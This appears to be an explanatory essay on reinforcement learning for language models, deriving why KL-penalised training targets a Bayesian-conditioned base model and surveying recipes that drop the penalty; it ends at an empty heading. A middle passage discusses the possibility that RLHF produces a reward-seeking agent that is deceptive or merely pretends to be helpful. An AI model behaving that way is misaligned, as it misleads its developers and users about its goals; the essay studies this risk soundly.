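# Reinforcement learning without KL penalties and the limits of viewing it as conditioning

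## What it means to say that reinforcement learning conditions a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers run this stage after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They use reinforcement learning to make chat assistants more helpful, and they use much more of it to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

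One popular form of reinforcement learning for language models subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the ideal result of this training is the distribution you get by treating the starting model as a prior and updating it on the reward by Bayes' rule. Loosely, the training conditions the model on doing well. To condition a distribution on a fact is to discard the possibilities that contradict the fact and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. This adds no new possibilities and keeps the relative probabilities of those that remain. If training worked this way, it would be easier to predict how a trained model will behave, because the new model would be tied to an older one that can be studied. But *Reinforcement Learning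 from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the subject, notes that penalties have become less common with the move to reasoning models, and that many recipes for training these models omit them.

### Texts, rewards and updates

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of that text. For example, if the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over every answer it could write. The base model is this distribution before reinforcement learning starts. Many researchers use the term only for a model that has just finished pretraining, but the mathematics is the same if the starting model has also had some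 supervised training on example dialogues.

A reward is a number assigned to a finished text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model assigns it, and developers train that model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often assign the reward instead, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the result and not on the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its final answer. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it was muddled or a valid proof. Training still changes the probability of the trace as well as that of the answer.

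Most of the algorithms in use are policy gradient methods, where the "policy" is the model being trained. The trainer samples some answers and computes, for each one, the change in weights that would make it more probable. It then moves the weights in that direction if the answer scored above a baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scored below. Lambert explains that this setting is simpler than the one reinforcement learning was originally developed for. A game-playing program makes a move, sees a new position and moves again. When a language model is trained, the whole answer usually counts as one action, which ends the episode.

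Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several update steps from each batch. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) accounts for this by tracking the ratio between each token's new probability and its old one. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the update favours, the token stops contributing to the update. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward from a partial text, which supplies the baseline. The margin is measured from the model that generated the latest batch, so it limits how far the model moves on each batch but does little to limit how far it moves over many batches.

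Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the incorrect ones −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, giving +1.73 and −0.58. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the reward does not change the model.

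### The distance in the penalty

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over texts y,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all texts. In words: draw texts from p, note how many times more probable each is under p than under q, and average the logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

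Suppose the base model answers some question correctly 10% of the time and a trained version does so 50% of the time. Counting only whether the answer is correct, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51 nats. In the other direction, it is 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. The two directions differ far more at the extremes. The divergence of a model that is always right from the base model is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, while the divergence of the base model from that model is infinite, because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers that the other never gives.

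The KL penalty used in training takes the model being trained as its first argument and the base model as its second. The penalty can therefore stay finite when the trained model stops writing things the base model would have written, but it is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to something the base model would never write.

### Deriving the equivalence

Fix a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability of text y under the model in training, and π₀(y) its probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from which the penalty measures distance. The reference is usually the base model, and the derivation takes it to be. Let r(y) be the reward. The KL coefficient β sets the price of one nat. The trainer wants to maximise

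J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π₀),

with E the average over texts drawn from π. Both terms are averages over the same texts, so they go under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Now take −β outside and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence already. What stands in the way is that the expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all texts. Let Z be whatever it does sum to, and divide by it:

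T(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

T is the tilted distribution: the base model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalised. Putting Z·T(y) in place of the bracket gives

J(π) = −β KL(π, T) + β log Z.

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the KL term. By Gibbs' inequality, that term is never negative and is zero only when π = T. The objective therefore has a unique maximum at π = T, where it equals β log Z. Korbak and colleagues write the last line with a proportionality sign and drop the constant. Lambert keeps the constant and applies the argument to each prompt separately, with a different Z for each.

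The constant is useful for checking numbers. Take the question that the base model gets right 10% of the time, with an outcome reward, and set β to 0.455, which makes exp(1/β) equal to 9. Then Z = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and the tilted distribution is correct 0.9/1.8 = 50% of the time. Compare it with the base model and with the filtered model, which is the base model with all incorrect texts removed and the ratios among correct ones left alone:

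| Distribution | Success rate | KL from the base model | Objective J | KL from the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| Tilted distribution | 50% | 0.511 | 0.268 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 100% | 2.303 | −0.048 | 0.693 |

In every row, J equals 0.268 minus 0.455 times the value in the last column, up to rounding. At this β, the filtered model has a lower J than the untrained model, despite its perfect accuracy.

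The theorem determines the proportions among correct answers as well as the success rate. Suppose the 10% of correct answers consists of 8% that solve the problem by algebra and 2% that reach the right number by luck. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, 9/1.8 = 5. They rise to 40% and 10%, and their ratio stays four to one. A trained model that used algebra 49% of the time and reached the answer by luck 1% of the time would have the same success rate and average reward, but its distribution would not be the tilted one.

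### Where Bayes comes in

T has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood of the evidence and Z as the normaliser. A likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed one, so the appendix of Korbak and colleagues, which also sets β to 1, assumes that the reward is never positive. This assumption does not restrict the result for bounded rewards, because subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward scales the exponential and Z by the same factor and leaves T unchanged.

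Doing this to an outcome reward leaves 0 for correct texts and −1 for incorrect ones. The evidence can then be read as a pass from a lenient grader, who passes every correct text and passes an incorrect one with probability exp(−1/β), which is one in nine in the example. If we sample from the base model and keep only the texts that the grader passes, we keep all of the correct 10% and a ninth of the incorrect 90%, which is another 10%. Half of the kept texts are correct, as in the table. A smaller β makes the grader stricter and moves the tilted distribution towards the filtered model.

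Rewards that do not come from a yes-or-no check are harder to interpret as evidence for anything in particular. To make the interpretation clear, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models might be used safely as predictors, suggests asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. If β is 1, the optimum is then the original model conditioned on the output having that property.

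Posteriors of this kind are hard to sample from, even though they are easy to write down. One can draw samples and discard the failures, as with the grader, but that wastes most of the computation when success is rare. The standard alternative is variational inference, which takes a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and searches for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The last form of J describes this search, where the family contains every distribution that some setting of the network's weights can produce. Statisticians call J/β the evidence lower bound. It equals log Z minus KL(π, T), so it never exceeds log Z. With the shifted reward, log Z is the logarithm of the fraction of base-model texts that the grader passes.

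The order of the two distributions also matters when training doesn't reach the exact optimum. At the optimum, π equals T and the divergence is zero in either order. Because the average runs over texts from the model in training, the model is penalised little for leaving out a whole region of the target. Lambert describes this as mode seeking, the tendency to settle on one cluster of good answers and ignore others. Korbak and colleagues point to another method, generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence with the target in first place and so penalises omissions heavily. They conclude that fine-tuning consists of two tasks, choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and that either can fail even when the other succeeds.

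### What the theorem assumes

Four conditions have to hold before anyone can infer from the theorem that a particular trained model is the tilted distribution.

1. β is above zero. The derivation divides by it. With β at zero the objective is plain expected reward, and any distribution that puts all its weight on top-scoring texts maximises it. If a single text has the highest reward, the optimum is to write that text every time. With an outcome reward and many correct texts, the filtered model is one optimum among countless others, and the objective gives no reason to prefer it.

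2. The reference model stays fixed. T is a tilted version of one particular π₀. If the trainer replaces the reference with a newer checkpoint halfway through, the objective changes and so does its optimum.

3. The policy class contains the target. T is a formula, and there may be no setting of the network's weights that reproduces it. Korbak and colleagues say so themselves. The best the network can then do is the member of its family nearest to T, and nothing in the proof guarantees that this member keeps the four-to-one ratio between algebra and luck. The same weights also have to serve every prompt, so a good fit on one may cost something on another.

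4. The optimiser reaches the maximum. The theorem locates the top of the hill and is silent about the path. A run that stops early may be anywhere on the slope. Sampling adds a difficulty of its own, because an update can directly reinforce only texts that somebody has sampled: a correct method that the base model uses once in a million attempts will probably not turn up in a hundred thousand, although T gives it a definite share.

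There is evidence that the path has regularities of its own. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and Korbak and colleagues list this among the things the Bayesian account does not yet explain. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe that the formal result carries over to runs held back only by early stopping or by PPO's limit on each step. But they treat results about limits as only suggestive of what happens in practice, and they suspect that the kind of restraint may matter little. That suspicion needs measurements to support it.

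### Two claims that share a name

People who say that reinforcement learning "just conditions" a model may have either of two things in mind.

According to the conditioning view of outputs, the trained model produces texts with the frequencies given by the tilted distribution or the filtered model. With enough samples and access to the base model's probabilities, one can check this without assuming anything about how the network works internally.

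A pretrained model has learned to continue documents by all sorts of people, which requires inferring from the opening lines what sort of person is writing. On the conditioning view of characters, further training shifts the model's weighting among the characters or authors it can already simulate, without creating new ones.

Hubinger and colleagues gave an early and careful version of this view, which they called the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". It holds that RLHF still produces a predictive model, one "implementing a particular conditional of a pre-trained distribution". The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. In their account, a predictive model re-weights not only the possible authors of a text but every hidden circumstance in the world that could have led to it. A prompt conditions on the exact words that open a document, while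 a reward can impose a looser condition, that the document should satisfy some description. They think it matters a lot whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, developers can look for a safe condition and choose a reward that selects it, whereas an agent would go on pursuing its objective whatever condition they had in mind.

They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain", and give two ways it could fail. Training might turn the machinery that the model uses to predict goal-directed people into the driver of the model's own behaviour, and strip away the rest of the prediction. Or the condition might be so complex that the network can more easily represent a simple agent that works out for itself what earns reward. Even if the hypothesis holds, the reward may not determine which condition the model ends up with. Training for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is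 an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more recent statement of the conditioning view, which it labels "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, a pretrained model that receives an input holds an implicit distribution over hypotheses about its context, such as what sort of author wrote the input. Each training episode acts as evidence. Training the model to produce a given output raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted that output and lowers the weight of those that predicted the opposite. The trained model still predicts text, but from the revised weights. Marks, Lindsey and Olah present this as an especially stringent form of the idea that training only draws out what a model already has, and judge it "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". They defend a looser view, in which pretraining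 teaches the model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

The theorem refers only to texts, their probabilities and their rewards, not to authors, but one can add authors as an extra assumption. Suppose half of the base model's answers to the 10% question come from a careful author who is right 16% of the time, and half from a careless one who is right 4% of the time. If the incorrect answers are removed, the careful author accounts for 80% of those that remain, so the two views agree on this prompt.

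The two views need not agree on other prompts. Suppose the training set contained only mathematics, and the same model is asked for a letter of apology. The objective has no term for that prompt, so a model that still splits its letters evenly between the two authors satisfies the theorem. On the character view, the careful author should now write most of the letters too. That is a claim about how training on some prompts carries over to others, which the derivation does not cover.

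The two kinds of updating also accumulate differently. The target T is fixed, so on the mathematics question the odds on the careful author never exceed four to one, however long the run lasts. If each training episode instead counts as new evidence, the odds multiply. If the correct answer is a single short text, five episodes would take the odds from even to 1,024 (4⁵) to one.

Models with the same distribution over outputs can also produce it in different ways. A predictor of careful authors and an agent that has worked out what the grader wants could write the same answers, with the same frequencies, on every training prompt. Hubinger and colleagues write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make their hypothesis true. This conclusion also assumes that a network which matches the conditional on the training prompts computes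 it the way the pretrained model would, and so extends it to new prompts in the same way. That assumption may well be right, since the network starts out as the pretrained model and a penalty discourages large changes, but the proof doesn't establish it.

A model might also fail in the opposite way, by settling on one stock phrasing for every correct solution. This would clearly break the ratios in T, even though the model could still write every line as the careful author would.

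## Working out the conditional distribution that a small penalty aims at

To check whether a trained model is the base model conditioned on success, we need to know exactly which distribution the training objective favours. With an outcome reward, this target distribution is easy to write down. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct text by the same factor, so the target's success rate on a prompt depends only on the KL coefficient and the base model's success rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the formulas and examines what happens to them as the coefficient shrinks.

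### From the coefficient to a success rate

Call the base model's success rate on the prompt A. Before renormalisation, correct texts have a total weight of A·e^(1/β) in the tilted distribution, and incorrect texts have a weight of 1 − A. The target success rate is therefore

μ = A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β)).

In terms of odds, the tilt simply multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Solving for β gives the coefficient that aims at a chosen success rate:

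1/β = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A) / A ).

The KL divergence of this target from the base model is

κ(μ) = μ log( μ / A ) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ) / (1 − A) ),

which is the calculation that gave 0.51 nats for a move from 10% to 50%. The cost is zero when μ equals A and rises with μ, but it has a ceiling. At a success rate of 100% it reaches −log A, the divergence of the filtered model from the base model.

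| Base success rate A | β that aims at 90% | KL cost at 90% (nats) | KL cost of the filtered model (nats) | Success rate that β = 0.1 aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 99.995% |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 99.96% |
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 | 95.7% |

A 90% target requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the base model is right 90% of the time, no tilt is needed. Dymetman concludes that β describes a run's target poorly, and suggests choosing the target success rate instead, estimating the base model's success rate A from a batch of samples, and computing β from the target and A. The problem also arises within a single run, because a training set contains easy and hard prompts and the trainer usually sets one β for all of them. The β that gives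 a target of 90% on a prompt the base model solves 10% of the time gives a target of 99% on one it solves half the time, but only 7.5% on one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

These differences disappear at the small coefficients now in use. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and treats a β of 0.1 as a strong penalty. Even with that coefficient, the target has nearly perfect accuracy on most prompts, as the last column of the table shows. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, or about 10^434, so the target is practically always right on any prompt that the base model can solve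 at all. If a run with that coefficient still gets a third of its training answers wrong, it has not reached the tilted distribution.

The cost formula also gives the price of departing from the conditional. Among all distributions with success rate μ, the tilted one is closest to the base model. For any other distribution q with the same success rate,

KL(q, base) = κ(μ) + KL(q, T),

where T is the tilted distribution with that success rate. Take the model that solves the 10% question by algebra 49% of the time and by luck 1% of the time, when T has 40% and 10%. Its success rate costs 0.511 nats, and its changed ratio costs another 0.076. The objective charges β times that second amount for the change in the ratio. At a β of 0.455 the charge is 0.035 of a reward point, and at 0.001 it is less than a ten-thousandth.

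### The filtered model as a limit

As β goes to zero, the probability of incorrect texts also goes to zero, and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model. Kruszewski and colleagues proved that the probability of each text converges. They also point out that the filtered model is the unique distribution closest to the base model among those that produce only correct texts. Korbak and colleagues had proposed it directly as the target for yes-or-no requirements, such as never swearing.

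Dymetman adds that the convergence holds only for the forward KL divergence, which takes the target distribution, here the filtered model, as its first argument. For the tilted distribution, this divergence is −log μ, which goes to zero as μ approaches one. The reverse divergence, which takes the target as its second argument, is infinite at every positive β because the tilted distribution still gives some wrong answers. For example, with β at 0.1 and a base success rate of 1%, the tilted distribution is wrong about 0.45% of the time, and the forward divergence is 0.0045 nats.

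Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL divergence. A standard language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, including the incorrect texts that the filtered model excludes, so its reverse divergence from the filtered model is always infinite. Because the divergence can't distinguish good approximations from bad ones, training can only target tilted distributions near the filtered model, not the filtered model itself.

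The forward divergence is finite, and some methods minimise it. The simplest is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the trainer samples answers from the base model, discards the incorrect ones and trains the network to imitate the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this procedure directly targets the filtered model. Like any method that discards failures, it needs many samples when success is rare.

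When β is exactly zero, the filtered model is only one of many optima, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. Another is a model that writes the same correct answer every time. Kruszewski and colleagues saw an example of this in a model trained by GRPO without a penalty, where all 16 solutions they sampled for one theorem-proving problem were identical.

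So an objective with a β of zero behaves differently from the limit of objectives with smaller and smaller β. For a distribution q that contains only correct texts, the objective is

J(q) = 1 − β [ −log A + KL(q, filtered) ].

At any positive β, the filtered model scores higher on the objective than every other distribution q of this kind, by a margin of β·KL(q, filtered). This margin shrinks in proportion to β and is zero when β is zero. Dividing the whole objective by β would keep the margin constant, but it would also multiply the reward term and its sampling noise by 1/β. In practice, the protection a small penalty gives depends on the size of the margin relative to everything else that moves the model.

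### What narrowing costs

As a hypothetical example, suppose that β is 0.001, that the base model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, and that one solution method accounts for a tenth of that 1%. Also suppose that an answer is 5,000 tokens long and that the base model's log-probability for one particular correct answer averages −0.3 nats per token, or a probability of about 74% for a typical token.

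| Distribution | Success rate | KL from the base model (nats) | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Filtered model | 100% | 4.6 | 0.0046 | 0.995 |
| Correct answers by the one method only | 100% | 6.9 | 0.0069 | 0.993 |
| One exact text, every time | 100% | about 1,500 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Moving from the base model to the filtered model costs 4.6 nats, or 0.0046 of a reward point, and gains 0.99. Discarding nine tenths of the correct probability to keep one method costs a further 2.3 nats, or 0.0023. Repeating one exact text costs about 1.5 points, which is more than the whole reward for being right, so even the untrained model scores better. The penalty therefore forbids a model from repeating one long text but hardly resists a model that keeps to one method. (The arithmetic takes the penalty as a sum over the whole text, and recipes that average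 it over tokens rescale β.)

The two KL divergences differ so much because every token of an exact text adds to the divergence, while the divergence for a method depends only on the logarithm of its share, however long the answers are. Consistent with this, a lemma in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on training without labelled answers, states that the KL divergence from collapsing the reasoning text grows at least in proportion to the text's length. The proof assumes that a collapsed trace departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of its positions. A model that settles on one method can instead depart from the base model at the few points where it chooses the method, and then write much as the base model would.

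On prompts with short answers, a β of 0.001 also does little to discourage even a model that always writes the same thing. At the same 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token answer would total 60 nats, so the penalty would be 0.06 of a point.

Narrowing always increases the penalty, so an optimiser that reached the exact optimum would not narrow at all. The danger is that narrowing may come with a small gain in accuracy. In the illustration, a gain of 0.23 percentage points is enough to offset the penalty for restricting the model to one method. Dymetman gives the general rule that one distribution scores higher than another on the objective if its advantage in success rate exceeds β times its extra divergence from the base model.

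He illustrates the rule with a world of five texts, three of them correct. The filtered model gives the correct texts probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps exactly these proportions among its correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the third text. The second candidate is 0.78 nats further from the base model but five points more accurate, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. A coefficient of 0.001 is far below that threshold.

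If the network could represent the filtered model, neither candidate would matter, because the filtered model beats both at small β. Dymetman argues that it usually can't. A network can write one correct text by learning the next token at each step along a single path, but to match the filtered model it has to get the proportions right at every point where correct answers diverge. For some checkers, no network of the standard kind can do this. He describes the resulting tendency to favour a few texts as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, though his toy experiment supports it.

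Differences in reliability also shift the model toward the more reliable method. Suppose the base model uses two methods equally often, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. The filtered model uses them in the ratio nine to eight, or about 53% to 47%. This assumes that training can remove the wrong attempts within each method and leave the right ones. If updates can only make a whole method more or less common, each method has a fixed average reward, 0.9 or 0.8, and the optimum multiplies the odds of using the more reliable one by e^(0.1/β). With β at 0.001, that factor is e^100, and the less reliable method almost disappears.

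Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of texts that training updates push up or down together. If the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β, the penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. The theorem treats each strategy's reward as fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to avoid a method's typical mistakes. Real networks can probably learn to avoid some of those mistakes but not all. A right-or-wrong reward therefore guarantees equal treatment for correct texts, but not for methods that succeed at different rates.

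### When the reward has grades

Many rewards give some correct or acceptable texts a higher score than others. GX-Chen and colleagues compare any two texts in the tilted distribution, where the normalising constant cancels out:

log( T(y₁) / T(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

When two texts have equal rewards, the last term is zero and their probability ratio is the same as under the base model at any β. When the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. For two texts that are equally likely under the base model, a reward gap of 0.1 at a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward text more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

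A small β therefore conditions on the best score rather than a good one. Dymetman shows that if some texts reach the maximum score, the tilted distribution tends to the base model conditioned on that score as β goes to zero. Suppose that 1% of the base model's essays earn 0.9 and one in a million earns 1.0. Conditioning on a score of at least 0.9 would leave ten thousand essays with 0.9 for every perfect one. In the tilted distribution, perfect essays outnumber those with 0.9 once β falls below 0.1/log(10,000), or about 0.011. At β = 0.001, they do so by a factor of around 10^39.

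GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of threshold in a small simulation with two clusters of good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the crossover is at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the cluster that the trained policy favored did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

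GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalised objective is often the cause of lost diversity, even when every correct answer earns the same reward. Kruszewski and colleagues consider the target sound and attribute the loss to the reverse divergence. For right-or-wrong rewards, the disagreement is largely about what counts as diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward text to have a high probability. If 99% of the base model's correct answers use one method, the filtered model fails this requirement even though it preserves the base model's ratios exactly. A trained model that matches the filtered model has not collapsed in the sense that matters for the conditioning view, because the right comparison is with the base model's correct answers rather than an even spread.

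Their remedy is to add a small reward for correct answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. Even a very small reward can change the ratio between two kinds of correct answer. In the earlier example, the base model solved the problem by algebra four times as often as by luck. With a β of 0.001, adding 0.001 × log 4, or about 0.0014, to the reward for lucky answers would make the two equally common at the optimum.

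Any small addition to an outcome reward has this kind of effect, whether or not the trainer intends it. If a length penalty gives the longer of two correct answers 0.01 less reward, a β of 0.001 multiplies the odds of the shorter answer over the longer one by e^10, or about 22,000. The optimal policy is then closer to the base model conditioned on correct, short answers than to the base model conditioned on correct answers.

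## Reading a training recipe for what holds the model to its starting point

With a small KL coefficient, the training target is close to the filtered model only if the penalty is measured from the base model throughout and computed as the theorem assumes. Many published recipes break one of these conditions, and others have no penalty. The details that help show a run's target are the KL coefficient, the reference model, how often the developers replaced it, the clipping margin and the number of updates. The developers' reasons for their choices also help, because some imply that they never meant the model to stay near the base model.

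### Settings in published recipes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. To train the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model and rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The run used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and lasted 10,400 updates, and the reference model was replaced with the current model every 400 updates. By the end, the penalty measured distance from a model that had already received 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, so drift from the original pretrained model could accumulate across resets. The second model, DeepSeek-R1, was fine-tuned on thousands of worked examples before its first reinforcement learning stage, so even its first reference model had training beyond pretraining.

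*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero in Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO with no KL term in the loss or the reward. Mistral also removed the term for its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). By contrast, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for prolonged training, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model and the optimiser's internal state.

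| Recipe | KL penalty | Reference model | Clipping and length of run | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 updates | 10,400 updates | Resets balance exploration against stability |
| *DAPO* | None | None | Margins of 0.2 down and 0.28 up; 16 updates per batch of answers | Long-reasoning models move far from the start anyway |
| Liu and colleagues | None | None | Same margin up and down; 27 hours on eight GPUs | A rule-based checker stays accurate; saves memory and compute |
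| Hu and colleagues | None | None | Margin of 0.2; one update per batch; 1,200 updates | Best results in their own comparison |
| *Magistral* | None | None | Upper margin of 0.26 to 0.28 | The model moves far regardless; a reference copy costs compute |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Kept | Replaced periodically | Combined with DAPO's techniques | Stability and varied outputs |

The step counts are not directly comparable because each step is one update on 512 answers for DeepSeek and on 8,192 answers for Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' 1,200 steps therefore used about 9.8 million answers, while the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 5.3 million.

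Not every developer publishes these settings. In March 2025, *DAPO* said that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model and DeepSeek's report concealed key technical details. DeepSeek's paper now gives the values above. Lambert warns that a paper may leave out a technique its developers used, so a printed objective without a KL term is better evidence that they used no KL penalty than a paper that doesn't mention one. He describes the documentation of Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model from late 2025, as the most comprehensive of its kind, with checkpoints and data from each stage. Outsiders can use the checkpoints to measure how far the model moved instead of inferring it from settings. DeepSeek-V3.2, released weeks later, came with open weights but not open data.

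### Why developers drop the penalty, and why some keep it

One common reason for dropping the KL penalty is that models have to change a lot to learn long reasoning. *DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to adjust behaviour without straying far from the initial model, but a model learning to write long reasoning traces can diverge from it significantly, so the restriction is unnecessary. The paper's table of how much each technique contributed to the improvement has no row for the KL term, so this is an argument rather than a finding. *Magistral* gives a slightly different reason, that the model diverges substantially with or without the penalty, which would mean that removing it changes little.

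Hu and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that a KL penalty hinders training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its answers grew longest. Both kinds of penalty slowed training. The comparison measured accuracy and length, so we can't tell from it which version preserved the base model's relative probabilities of different correct answers.

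The claim that long traces must move far from the base model fits poorly with the conditioning view. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, keeping only its correct answers gives a model just 4.6 nats away, however long the answers are. But if training teaches a new style of working, and a 10,000-token trace departs from the base model by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total is 500 nats, and a penalty coefficient of 0.001 subtracts half a point of reward. A developer who drops the penalty to allow changes that large expects the model to do much more than select among the answers it already gave.

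A second argument, made by Liu and colleagues, is that a rule-based checker doesn't lose accuracy as the model moves away from the reference model, so the penalty isn't needed to keep the reward accurate. In RLHF it is, because a learned reward model is accurate only near the texts on which people compared answers, and those usually came from the reference model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory for holding the reference model and the computation for scoring every sampled answer with it. Lambert likewise attributes the change to longer runs and to rewards that are harder to over-optimise.

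A checker that is always right about the final answer removes one danger, but the model can still overfit to the training problems. In *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model's reward kept rising on the training problems while its score on a separate mathematics competition fell, although both measured the correctness of answers.

Those who keep the penalty mostly want stability. *Scaling Up RL* reports that DAPO's techniques and a higher sampling temperature slowed the loss of entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), but that a KL penalty worked better. As training went on, however, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so the recipe resets the reference model. Resets may also work better than gradually lowering the penalty's coefficient. They did in the RLHF experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking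 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), even though the two procedures have the same ideal target at each stage.

A KL penalty can stabilise training without tying the model to a base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO and penalised distance from the snapshot that had generated the latest answers, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without the penalty, errors increased over training when the only reward came at the end of each answer. Since there was no pretrained model, the penalty only kept the model close to the data it was learning from. A reader who saw "KL coefficient 0.04" in such a recipe could easily mistake it for a strong tie to the starting point.

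A larger KL coefficient does not always make training steadier. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a coefficient of 0.04 made answers abruptly longer and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, while 0.001 gave stable lengths and slightly better scores on three of four tests. This is one small comparison, and the scores differed by at most 2.4 points.

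The other reason to keep a penalty is to protect abilities that the training does not exercise. Dymetman warns that an objective with no reference to the base model risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training. The penalty-free runs show little sign of this on standard tests, although a model can keep its scores while changing how it reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues' largest model scored 74.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, against 55.1 for its base model and 69.2 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. Mistral found that training on text alone maintained or improved its model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software tools.

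### Why the printed coefficient can mislead

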